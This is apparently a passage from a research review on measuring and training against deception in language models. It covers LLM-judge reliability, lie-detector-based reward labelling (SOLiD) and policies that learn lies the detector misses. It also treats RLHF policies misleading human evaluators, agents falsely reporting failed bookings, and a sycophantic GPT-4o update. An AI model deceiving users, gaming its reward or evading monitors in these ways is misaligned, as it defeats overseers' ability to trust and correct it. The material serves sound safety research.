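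None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody has established the true labels of the 600 replies. Two judges may agree because both are right or because they make the same mistake. For example, if both took every false answer given under pressure to be deliberate, they would agree on the answers that came from confusion and mislabel all of them. The kappa of 0.80 shows that two judges apply the instructions consistently. To find out whether they apply them correctly, people would have to label the replies on which the judges differ and some of those on which they agree.

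### What changes with the judge

KnownLieBench tests whether its conclusions depend on using GPT-5.1 as the judge by having four other judges regrade the stored dialogues of three open-weight models. In each dialogue, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model, which is set to a low, medium or high level of trust. The agent always has an incentive to deny what the company owes, and in some dialogues it is also instructed to lie about it.

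Every judge's results supported the same three conclusions. Agents lied more often when instructed to than when they had only an incentive (nine of nine comparisons). More trusting customers caught fewer lies (six of six), and lies to them succeeded more often (six of six). The percentages differed between judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with people (kappa) and how far its results were from GPT-5.1's, in percentage points.

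| Judge | Kappa, first 30 items | Kappa, second 30 items | Lie rate, average shift | Lie rate, largest shift | Share of lies that succeed, average shift | Share of lies that customers catch, average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6.8 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 6.4 | 20.3 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
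| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 14.6 | 18.8 | 27.1 |

The first conclusion is robust partly because the difference is large. Across all eighteen models in the main test, agents lied in about 69% of cases when instructed to and about 25% when they had only an incentive. Even a shift of 20 points would not reverse that order. Comparisons between similar models are less reliable. With low-trust customers and only an incentive, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 50%, a difference smaller than the average shift from any change of judge. Their order would stay the same if a new judge moved both figures equally, but only three models were regraded, which is too few to test a ranking of eighteen.

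Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed most closely with people over the 60 items, yet its lie rates differed most from GPT-5.1's on average. This was partly because the grading program counted Claude Haiku 4.5's malformed outputs as "no lie". Excluding those outputs reduced the average difference to 5.4 points. The table measures distance from GPT-5.1 rather than from the truth, so Claude Haiku 4.5 may well be the more accurate of the two.

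As judges, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.1 gave similar lie rates, but their estimates of how often customers caught the lies differed by 27 points. A judge's accuracy at recognising lies is therefore weak evidence that it can tell whether the listener noticed them.

### Whether "deceptive" is the right label

People and judges who read the same text can agree on a wrong label, because the text may not show what the model believed or intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system systematically causes a false belief to achieve something. They raise three objections to existing examples.

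Some deceptive behaviour may be only a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea what its owner believes. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything either.

In harder cases, the behaviour looks more like planning. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have just acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

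A model may also lie because it takes the prompt as an invitation to play a character who lies, without intending to mislead anyone real. Many tests put the model in a fictional scene. In one MASK prompt, for example, it is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House.

The last objection is that a prompt may change what the model believes. A model that says one thing in a neutral conversation and the opposite under pressure may have been persuaded by the new prompt. Its second statement would then be sincere, though a researcher will be inclined to call it a lie.

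The objections about reflexes and acting are weaker if deception means giving a false impression that the model had the information to avoid. Alice is misled whether or not the model planned it, and so is a customer who doesn't know that the assistant is playing a character. These two objections matter most to anyone using current examples to test whether a detector would catch a scheming model. The objection about belief matters under either definition, because a model that has lost track of the truth is mistaken rather than deceptive.

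A judge also cannot tell from one false report whether a model consistently chooses to deceive or produced the falsehood by chance, because language models draw their words at random from a probability distribution. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that a model can produce a false report even though it ranked the truthful answer higher. For example, a model that gives "the test failed" a probability of 60% and the false "the test passed" 40% will report a pass four times in ten. At a temperature of 0.7, a setting that favours likelier words, the share falls to about 36%, and at zero the model always picks the truthful answer.

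### Fixing the facts or testing the belief

The simplest way to address doubts about what a model knows is to put the facts in the prompt, as DolusChat does. Xu and colleagues follow the same principle. In their example, a tool tells the agent that a file does not exist, and the judge checks whether the agent still claims to have downloaded it. The judge does not need to infer what the agent privately believes, because the agent had the information to report correctly. A false claim could still result from carelessness, since an agent can overlook or forget a line in its own records.

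Another reply is to test the model's belief separately. Before each KnownLieBench dialogue, the same model answers a neutral question about what the company owes, with no customer present and no incentive to deny it. Only cases it answers correctly count towards the lie rate. In cases where the company did owe something, models passed 89% to 100% of these checks.

A control condition also helps show whether chance explains the lies. In the sixteen models with published control results, agents with no incentive to deny the claim, sampled at the same temperature of 0.7, lied in at most 2.1% of cases. Chance at that rate cannot explain a rate of 53%, so the incentive must have made false claims more likely, though any single lie could still be due to chance.

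The neutral question shows only that the model knows what the company owes, but agents also invent fees, deadlines and system faults. To measure the effect of this gap, the researchers recalculated the results for fifteen models, counting only lies in dialogues where the agent never disclosed what the company owed. The lie rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7% when agents had only an incentive, and from 63.3% to 52.1% when they were instructed to lie. The broad order of the models stayed similar. Even the lower rates may include lies about fees or deadlines.

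Smith and colleagues warn that a belief the model states before the dialogue could still change during it. Asad and colleagues come closer to answering this objection by having each model rate, in its reply, how likely its answer was to be correct. They removed the ratings before GPT-5-Nano judged the replies. On MASK prompts with no instruction to lie, Qwen3-32B gave its flagged answers an average rating of 0.26 and its other answers 0.71. A model that rates its own answer as probably false has not been persuaded by the prompt.

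In a fresh conversation without the original instructions, Qwen3-32B rated the flagged answers even lower, at 0.16 on average. The result was less clear for GLM-4.7-Flash on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting motives. GLM-4.7-Flash rated its flagged answers 0.58 when it gave them and 0.56 in a fresh conversation. At least some of those answers may have been mistakes, or misleading replies that contained no false statement.

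Self-reports can also fail in the other direction. Asad and colleagues tested fine-tuned models from Liars' Bench, which answer wrongly after a trigger. When the trigger was a woman's name, two of the models gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. The training may have changed what these models treat as true, in which case the answers are mistakes, or it may have taught them to stand by a falsehood when asked. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right, and Asad and colleagues caution that a model's stated belief does not establish what it believes internally.

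### Omissions and long tasks

Omissions cause much of the disagreement between judges and people. In the check by Xu and colleagues, LLM judges and people mostly disagreed about information that an agent had quietly left out, and the judges were more sensitive to it. Luikham's judge gave low omission scores to nine replies that the person scored high. Most of these replies contained an invented fact, and the judge scored them as fabrication only. This rarely kept the judge from detecting deception, since only one of the 120 replies seemed deceptive to the person but got low scores from the judge for both fabrication and omission.

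The studies also treat omissions differently by design. KnownLieBench requires a quotation containing a false claim, so it would not count the reply about the serviced boiler, in which every statement is true. Asad and colleagues' instructions cover true statements selected to mislead, but only if there is evidence that the model meant to mislead. The same evasive reply could therefore raise the deception rate in one study and not in another.

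EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, puts the limit of the lies a judge can check at omission and distorted reporting in long tasks. A case from Liu and colleagues shows distorted reporting within a single exchange. A user with three working days and 50 test records demanded proof that a system had no defects. When the request was worded neutrally, GPT-5.5 replied that tests could not prove this. In a separate conversation, where the user also applied pressure, it redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects in the current tests, and concluded that the system qualified. To catch this, a judge has to compare the conclusion with the original demand and notice that the standard has changed.

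In a long task, the demand, the failed test and the final report may be many steps apart. Xu and colleagues found the highest deception rates in such tasks, up to 99.6% for Grok 4.5 under added pressure or other inducements. They measured the 97% agreement on a random sample of instances, so it does not establish how reliable the judge is on long tasks in particular.

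## Training experiments that use the scores as reward

A policy trained on a rater's scores may learn the kinds of deception that the rater misses. To test this, researchers train a policy on the scores and count how often it deceives afterwards.

The most controlled experiments come from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained policies on labels that favour a lie whenever a lie detector misses it. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with models up to 50 times larger.

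### Labelling with a lie detector

The method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), starts from a problem of cost. Expert labelers recognise lies but are too expensive to label a whole dataset, while cheaper labelers may prefer a plausible lie to an unwelcome truth. SOLiD uses a detector to choose which answers the experts see:

1. Experts mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of DolusChat for this.
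2. The developer trains a lie detector on these answers, using the model's activations at the end of each answer, halfway through its layers.
3. The detector checks all the other answers. Those it flags go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheaper labeler.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the labelers' choices, and then trains a policy on the reward model's scores.

In one DolusChat pair, the assistant works for an entertainment app, and its system prompt includes a log entry about a fault that led the app to recommend unsuitable content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply describes the fault, and the deceptive reply denies that there was one. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it, so their definition would not cover the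 true but misleading reply about the serviced boiler.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labels instead of using real labelers. They used the rewards given earlier (2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie), so an undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of labels and a flagged lie beats it in about 12%. (The paper prints 5% for the flagged lie, which is the Bradley-Terry formula's result against an answer worth 2 instead of 1.) The detector is not used after labelling, so the policy can learn to evade it only through the reward model.

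### When lying should stop paying

Let t be the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies that it flags. A lie from the dataset then earns on average

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

The truth earns 1, so lying stops paying once t exceeds one third.

However, the policy trains on the reward model's estimates, and the reward model learns only from which answer won each comparison. If it cannot distinguish flagged lies from missed ones, it will score all lies alike, based on how often lies win overall. Lies win about 0.73 − 0.61t of comparisons, which falls below one half when t exceeds 38%.

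| True positive rate | Average reward for a lie | Labels in which the lie wins | Missed lies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 73% | 1,000 |
| 33% | 1 | 53% | 667 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 30% | 300 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18% | 100 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 13% | 10 |

A detector that catches half of all lies should be good enough by either calculation, provided the policy's lies resemble those in the dataset. But if the policy learns which lies the detector misses and tells only those, each one earns a reward of 2, however accurate the detector is on other lies.

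### Policies that learned which lies pass

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and DPO. With GRPO, the policy generated eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely. DPO trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without using a reward model or having the policy generate answers.

The policies trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector's true positive rate was below roughly 70% to 75%. That threshold is about twice the true positive rate at which lying should have stopped getting more reward than honesty. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts.

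| Algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Labels in which the lie won | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Before any training, the same Llama model lied on about 22% of prompts, so two of the three policies became more honest. The first policy lied on 93% of prompts, even though honest answers were preferred in most of the comparisons used to train its reward model. Nearly all of its answers scored below the detector's labelling threshold, so the policy had learned to tell lies that the detector would not flag.

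Many of the deceptive answers that evaded the detector still received more suspicious scores than truthful answers do. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have flagged more honest answers. A developer who keeps a second, stricter check that isn't used in training could therefore notice that something had gone wrong.

Evasion became less common at high true positive rates partly because the reward model had fewer missed lies to learn from. When the detector catches 99% of lies, only 10 in every 1,000 deceptive answers show the reward model that a lie can be rewarded. To test this explanation, Cundy and Gleave trained another reward model directly on the assigned rewards, which show exactly which lies the detector missed. At a true positive rate of 70%, this model recognised about 55% of the missed lies, and policies trained on it lied in about 90% of their answers.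 At a rate of 88%, it recognised about 35%, and the policies lied in about 25% of their answers. The researchers doubt that the modest difference in recognition can alone explain the large difference in lying.

### Exploration and distance from the starting model

DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. GRPO can sample eight different lies for the same prompt and compare their scores, whereas DPO trains on one fixed lie and one fixed truth. DPO still learns the overall trend in the labels, which would explain why its policies lied gradually more as the detector got worse.

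The other influence is a penalty that most developers use to keep a policy close to a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the policy's answers have changed. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70% and the penalty was weak, around 90% of the GRPO policy's answers were lies that the detector missed, and the writing became repetitive and formulaic. A strong penalty brought lying close to zero. At a true positive rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

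So the penalty prevented deception partly by preserving the reference model's honesty. It would not prevent deception in this way if the reference model already lied often.

### Spending the same labels at random

A detector that misses the same kinds of lies every time gives the policy a pattern to exploit, whereas random checks by experts do not. Cundy and Gleave compare the two in a dataset of 120,000 answers, half of them lies, with a detector that flags 80% of lies and 1% of truthful answers. SOLiD then needs 54,600 expert labels, including 6,000 to train the detector. The same number of labels spread at random would cover 45.5% of all answers, and a lie would earn an average of 2 − 3 × 0.455 = 0.64 points. The paper gives −0.29, which does not follow from its formula, but either figure is below the 1 point for a truthful answer, so random checks would also have favoured honesty here.

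SOLiD has an advantage over random checking when lies are rare. If 5% of the answers in a very large dataset were lies, the same detector would flag about 5% of all answers. If that many answers were checked at random instead, a lie would earn an average reward of about 1.85, well above the reward for the truth. Under SOLiD, a lie would still average −0.4, as long as the policy had not learned to evade the detector.

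### Larger models and the reward model's preference

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested SOLiD on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Under the same KL penalty, models of different sizes move different distances from their reference models, so the researchers adjusted the penalty during each run to keep the KL divergence near 0.15.

Their main measure is undetected deception, the share of a policy's answers that GPT-4o judges deceptive and the lie detector does not flag. When the training labels came from a detector with a true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. For this measure, the researchers always set the detector to flag only answers to which it assigned at least a 99.9% probability of deception. The detector used for labelling could have a lower threshold,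 so the 14% may include lies that it would have flagged.

The downward trend was clear for Llama at true positive rates of 80% and above, even when excluding the 405-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained only once or a few times. The trend was clear for Qwen at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below. GPT-4o agreed with people on 86% of answers (kappa 0.72), so differences of a few points between policies mean little.

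Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward model favoured undetected lies. Their AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn undetected lie scores higher than a randomly drawn honest answer. A value above 0.5 means that the reward model tends to prefer the lie, so a high AUC is bad here, unlike for the judges of honesty described earlier. A reward model's scores are strictly comparable only within a prompt, but the two answers usually come from different prompts, so differences between prompts could hide part of the preference.

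Reward models with a higher AUC tended to produce more deceptive policies. The correlation between AUC and undetected deception, calculated separately for each model, ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen (1 is a perfect linear relationship). According to the researchers, a better detector leaves fewer missed lies in the data, which weakens the reward model's preference for them and so reduces the policy's incentive to lie.

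The correlation alone does not establish this chain of causes, because the same labels also shaped the reference model, which the researchers first trained to imitate the winning answers. When they estimated both influences together, the reward model's AUC and the reference model's rate of undetected deception each predicted the final rate. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they could not tell which mattered more.

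At true positive rates of 80% and below, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, yet larger policies did not become more deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that larger reference models lied less to begin with, which helps explain this result. A reward model's preference for lies is therefore not enough to predict how deceptive a policy will become, even when both come from the same labels.

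In one set of answers by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector missed a deceptive omission. An activist asks how preparations for a protest are going, and the assistant has been told in its prompt that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. Two policies replied without mentioning the leak. One gave a cheerful assessment, which the detector rated as certainly deceptive. The other raised different concerns about the protest, and the detector rated its reply as almost certainly not deceptive. Like the reply about the serviced boiler, the second reply sounds candid but leaves out the fact that matters. A single example does not show that the detector misses omissions more often than other lies.

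### Unfamiliar data and wrongly flagged answers

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detectors in their main experiments on the same kind of data that the detectors later checked. They also trained detectors on the MASK test and used them to label DolusChat. Undetected deception stayed close to the original level, particularly for larger models and at high true positive rates. But for Qwen, a detector that caught 90% of lies now flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. False alarms also rose when the detector was trained on answers from other companies' models but the policy's training data came from its own model. In that setup, the detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged more than half of truthful answers at high true positive rates.

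In standard SOLiD, a false alarm wastes an expert's time but leaves the reward unchanged, because the expert recognises the answer as truthful. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, drops the experts and gives every flagged answer −1, even if it is true. Although this penalises some honest answers, undetected deception was still about 10% to 20% at true positive rates of 90% and above. Results were also no worse with a MASK-trained detector, which wrongly flagged up to about half of truthful answers for the 8-billion-parameter model. Cundy and Gleave had initially been less sure of SOLiD-Defer. In their first trials, one policy lied much more at a true positive rate of 95%, possibly because false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacts to.

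### What the built-in preference rules out

The researchers in the FAR.AI experiments chose the rewards so that an undetected lie would beat the truth in 73% of comparisons, so the results do not show that ordinary reward models score lies above the truth. Real raters may be less biased than that. Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2, for example, usually scored a detailed correction above a false agreement. Every comparison in the experiments also paired a truth with a lie, whereas ordinary preference data includes many pairs that differ only in clarity or usefulness. A reward model trained on ordinary data would also learn to score those qualities, and lying would influence its scores less.

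The experiments do show that if its rater has such a preference, a policy can learn which lies go unpenalised and tell mostly those, even when the rater penalises the great majority of lies in its training data.

### People who check the trained policy's answers

Answers that fool a reward model may not fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether training a policy made people worse at judging its answers, using two tasks with known correct results.

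In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming task, from the APPS benchmark, used no reward model. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This rule was meant to imitate a person in a hurry. Its correlation with the judgments of the study's evaluators was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves.

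The reading policy was a version of Llama-2-7B, and the programming policy was a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. The readers could consult the passage, and the programmers could run their own tests on the code.

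| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

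People approved more answers after training, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The last column includes only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain an increase there. With the task-specific reward model, people's error rate after training was above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading experiments and for 90% of the programmers, so the increase did not come from just a few gullible evaluators. The programmers also didn't try less hard on programs written after training, since they spent slightly longer on them and ran slightly more tests.

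Wen and colleagues looked for causes in the answers and the evaluators' comments. The reading policy had already invented evidence before training, but with training the invented evidence became more convincing and the policy's arguments more consistent. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read and passed simple tests, including tests the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier for the evaluator to find.

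Policies rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the same training method could produce better answers.

### The missing stories

Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two problems in the reading experiments. The reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy also saw only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals and judged that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

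A policy in that position can do little better than guess an answer and argue well for it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The policy chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passages. Llama-2 could not read texts that long, so they switched to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and improved the reward model's instructions. Training on the reward model's scores now raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

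Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and instructions with the passages shortened again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Restoring the text therefore explains the gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove the original pattern. This conflicts with the critique's summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing text, and suggests that the original result was fragile.

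Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models deliberately. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that earlier studies of debate also withheld the passage from the judge. They added that training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies could not afford to train on long ones. They also said they had neither instructed the policy to deceive nor directly rewarded it for deceiving.

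The reply is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. Hiding the passage from the reward model is a fair way to imitate a hurried person, but hiding it from the policy leaves the policy no honest way to earn a high score. Chandna and colleagues also note that judges in the debate studies had other help, such as marks showing which quotations were genuine.

The missing passages also affect whether the answers were deceptive. A policy that could not have known the right option made a mistake when it chose the wrong one, but it could have avoided giving a false impression by not inventing a quotation to support its choice. This may be one reason why a lie detector failed in these experiments. Wen and colleagues trained a probe that worked well on a model deliberately built to write flawed code but did little better than chance on their own trained policy.

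The critique does not undermine all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so people's higher error rates remain valid observations about the policies that Wen and colleagues trained. They did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment either. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and programs could not exceed a fixed length, which may have encouraged dense code. But most of the problems were complete, so the programming results are probably the more informative of the two.

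### Good writing that carries a bias

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training can reinforce an unwanted trait even when labelers judge quality well. Developers often collect preferences on answers written by the model they intend to train. If that model writes better when it expresses a bias, labelers will choose the biased answers for their quality. Their choices don't record why they preferred those answers, so the reward model may learn to reward the bias as well.

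Suppose the letting agency's assistant writes clear, detailed replies when it hides a fault and clumsy ones when it admits one. A labeler who doesn't know about the boiler would pick the clear replies, and the reward model could learn to score replies higher when they hide faults.

*Alignment Tampering* tested other biases, including biases toward particular keywords, sexist messages, brand promotion and pursuit of the model's own goals. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling amplified them. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust could not fully remove the biases without lowering answer quality. These biases need not involve a false impression, so applying the results to deception is an inference from the mechanism.

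### Approval from simulated users

A company can also collect ratings from its users, who cost nothing but may reward an answer for pleasing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll also co-wrote a critique of the reading experiments. He and his co-authors on that critique accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they object to the evidence about training on paid labelers' preferences.

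Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds. In each round, the policy talked with users played by a language model, which then rated the conversations. The researchers trained the policy to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then used the updated policy in the next round.

One of their four settings directly tests deception. A user asks the assistant to book a restaurant or a trip, and the booking system returns an error that only the assistant can see. Trained policies learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. Some also tried to talk the user out of the booking after it had failed. The policy had seen the error, so the false report is deception and not a mistake. This setting closely resembles the hidden installation error in Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation.

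In the other settings, policies learned to encourage harmful habits, steer users towards dangerous decisions and agree with extreme political views. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss such behaviour. The trained policies also often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

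The researchers tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the policies' results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using LLM judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data was somewhat more effective, but in some settings it backfired and the policies learned subtler forms of manipulation. This is probably because the filter removes only the conversations the judge flags, so the problematic ones it misses remain among the well-rated examples. SOLiD has a similar weakness, although it penalises the lies it detects instead of only removing them.

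The users were simulated, so these results are limited evidence about real users. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected problems, and they consider the simulated feedback plausible for at least some minorities of users, not for users in general. The experiments also use the users' ratings directly as reward, so they do not test whether a reward model would have created the same incentive.

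### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Something comparable happened with a deployed model in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company said several changes may have contributed, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

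Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The company's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

This is a company's diagnosis after the event, and it does not separate the effect of the user ratings from the effects of the other changes. Flattery is also not always deceptive. Still, the case shows that a change in what a developer rewards can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic without the problem showing up in the usual quality measures.

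## How large the score gaps are and how far the statistics can be trusted

The experiments report score gaps as win rates, AUCs or points on several scales, so the gaps are hard to compare directly. Standardising them makes many comparable, but this relies on assumptions that the data do not always meet.

### From a win rate to a standardised gap

Let D be the score gap (honest minus deceptive) in one matched pair. Over many pairs, D has an average μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much D varies from pair to pair. The standardised gap is μ / σ. If D follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

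honest win rate = Φ(μ / σ), and so μ / σ = Φ⁻¹(honest win rate)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

In Chua and Evans's cue experiment, replies that concealed the cue's influence beat replies that admitted it in 63% of untied pairs for Gemini and 71% for Qwen. The honest win rates are therefore 37% and 29%, which give standardised gaps of Φ⁻¹(0.37) = −0.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.29) = −0.55. A negative gap means the deceptive reply scored higher.

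An AUC needs a different conversion because it compares answers drawn at random from two groups instead of two answers to the same prompt. The usual measure for independent groups is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).

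The standardised gap and d can differ widely for the same scores. Some prompts produce high scores for both honest and deceptive answers, and comparing matched pairs cancels this shared variation. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, then σ = s × √(2(1 − ρ)). Suppose honest answers average 1 point more than deceptive ones, s is 2 points and ρ is 0.75. Then σ is 1.41, the standardised gap is 0.71 and the honest answer wins 76% of matched pairs, but d is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.64. Converting one measure into the other requires ρ. Qwen's standardised gap of 0.55 would correspond to a d of 0.78 if ρ were 0 and 0.35 if ρ were 0.8.

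| Comparison | What the rater judged | Reported figure | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement and plain correction (Sharma and colleagues) | Quality | Deceptive answer wins 95% | −1.64 (paired) |
| Concealing and admitting replies, Qwen (Chua and Evans) | Instruction following | Deceptive answer wins 71% | −0.55 (paired) |
| Concealing and admitting replies, Gemini (Chua and Evans) | Instruction following | Deceptive answer wins 63% | −0.33 (paired) |
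| False agreement and detailed correction, hardest misconceptions (Sharma and colleagues) | Quality | Deceptive answer wins 45% | +0.13 (paired) |
| Lies in the MASK setting (Wang and colleagues) | Factual accuracy | AUC 0.95 | 2.33 (Cohen's d) |
| Secret side constraint (Wang and colleagues) | Factual accuracy | AUC 0.80 | 1.19 (Cohen's d) |
| Password lock (Wang and colleagues) | Factual accuracy | AUC 0.64 | 0.51 (Cohen's d) |

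Some of these gaps are much less certain than others. The 45% figure comes from 33 misconceptions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 62%. The standardised gap could therefore be anywhere from +0.58 to −0.31, so it is unclear which answer the preference model favoured. The 95% figure comes from 266 misconceptions, and its interval is about 92% to 98%, so the direction of that gap is clear.

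Shapira and colleagues' results do not belong in the table because they compare averages of 64 answers rather than single answers. Corrections had the higher average score on 60% to 70% of their prompts, which would convert to a gap of 0.25 to 0.52. Averaging removes much of the random variation between answers, so σ is smaller and the standardised gap is larger than for single answers.

### Why reward points do not compare

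Raw differences in reward are not comparable between reward models, because doubling every score doubles the gap but leaves each ranking and win rate unchanged. Training choices also affect the scale. Hollinsworth and colleagues used label smoothing, which gives 5% of each label's weight to the answer the labeler rejected. The training penalty is then lowest at a gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 points, even when one kind of answer wins every comparison. Without smoothing, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly could keep lowering its penalty by widening the gap. A gap of 3 points may therefore be about the widest that training favors in one reward model and ordinary in another.

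Score gaps from different LLM judges aren't directly comparable either, even when the judges use the same fixed scale. Eshuijs and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku generally gave higher manipulation scores than GPT-4.1 nano, and suggested that the two judges apply different thresholds. Dividing each judge's gap by the standard deviation of its own score differences would make the gaps comparable.

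### How ties can reverse a ranking

The JUSSA poem test shows how much depends on ties. GPT-4.1 nano had to rate the flattering review of each poem as more sycophantic than the objective one. The published percentages correspond to these counts for 300 poems:

| Format | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right, ties dropped | Right, ties count half | Right, ties count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
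| Side by side | 266 | 0 | 34 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Single scoring | 127 | 171 | 2 | 98.4% | 70.8% | 42.3% |
| With steered alternative | 230 | 62 | 8 | 96.6% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

(The paper prints 1.0% for the wrong single scores, but three wrong pairs would bring the total to 301.)

Single scoring is the best format if ties are dropped, with a standardised gap of 2.16, and the worst if ties count as half, with a gap of 0.55. Dropping ties measures how reliable nano's scores are when they differ. Counting ties as half measures how often someone would pick the right review by following the scores and tossing a coin when they tie.

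A third conversion uses all three counts. Suppose nano's impression of the two reviews varies continuously, but it gives equal scores whenever the difference is small. The standardised gap is then

[Φ⁻¹(share right) − Φ⁻¹(share wrong)] / 2

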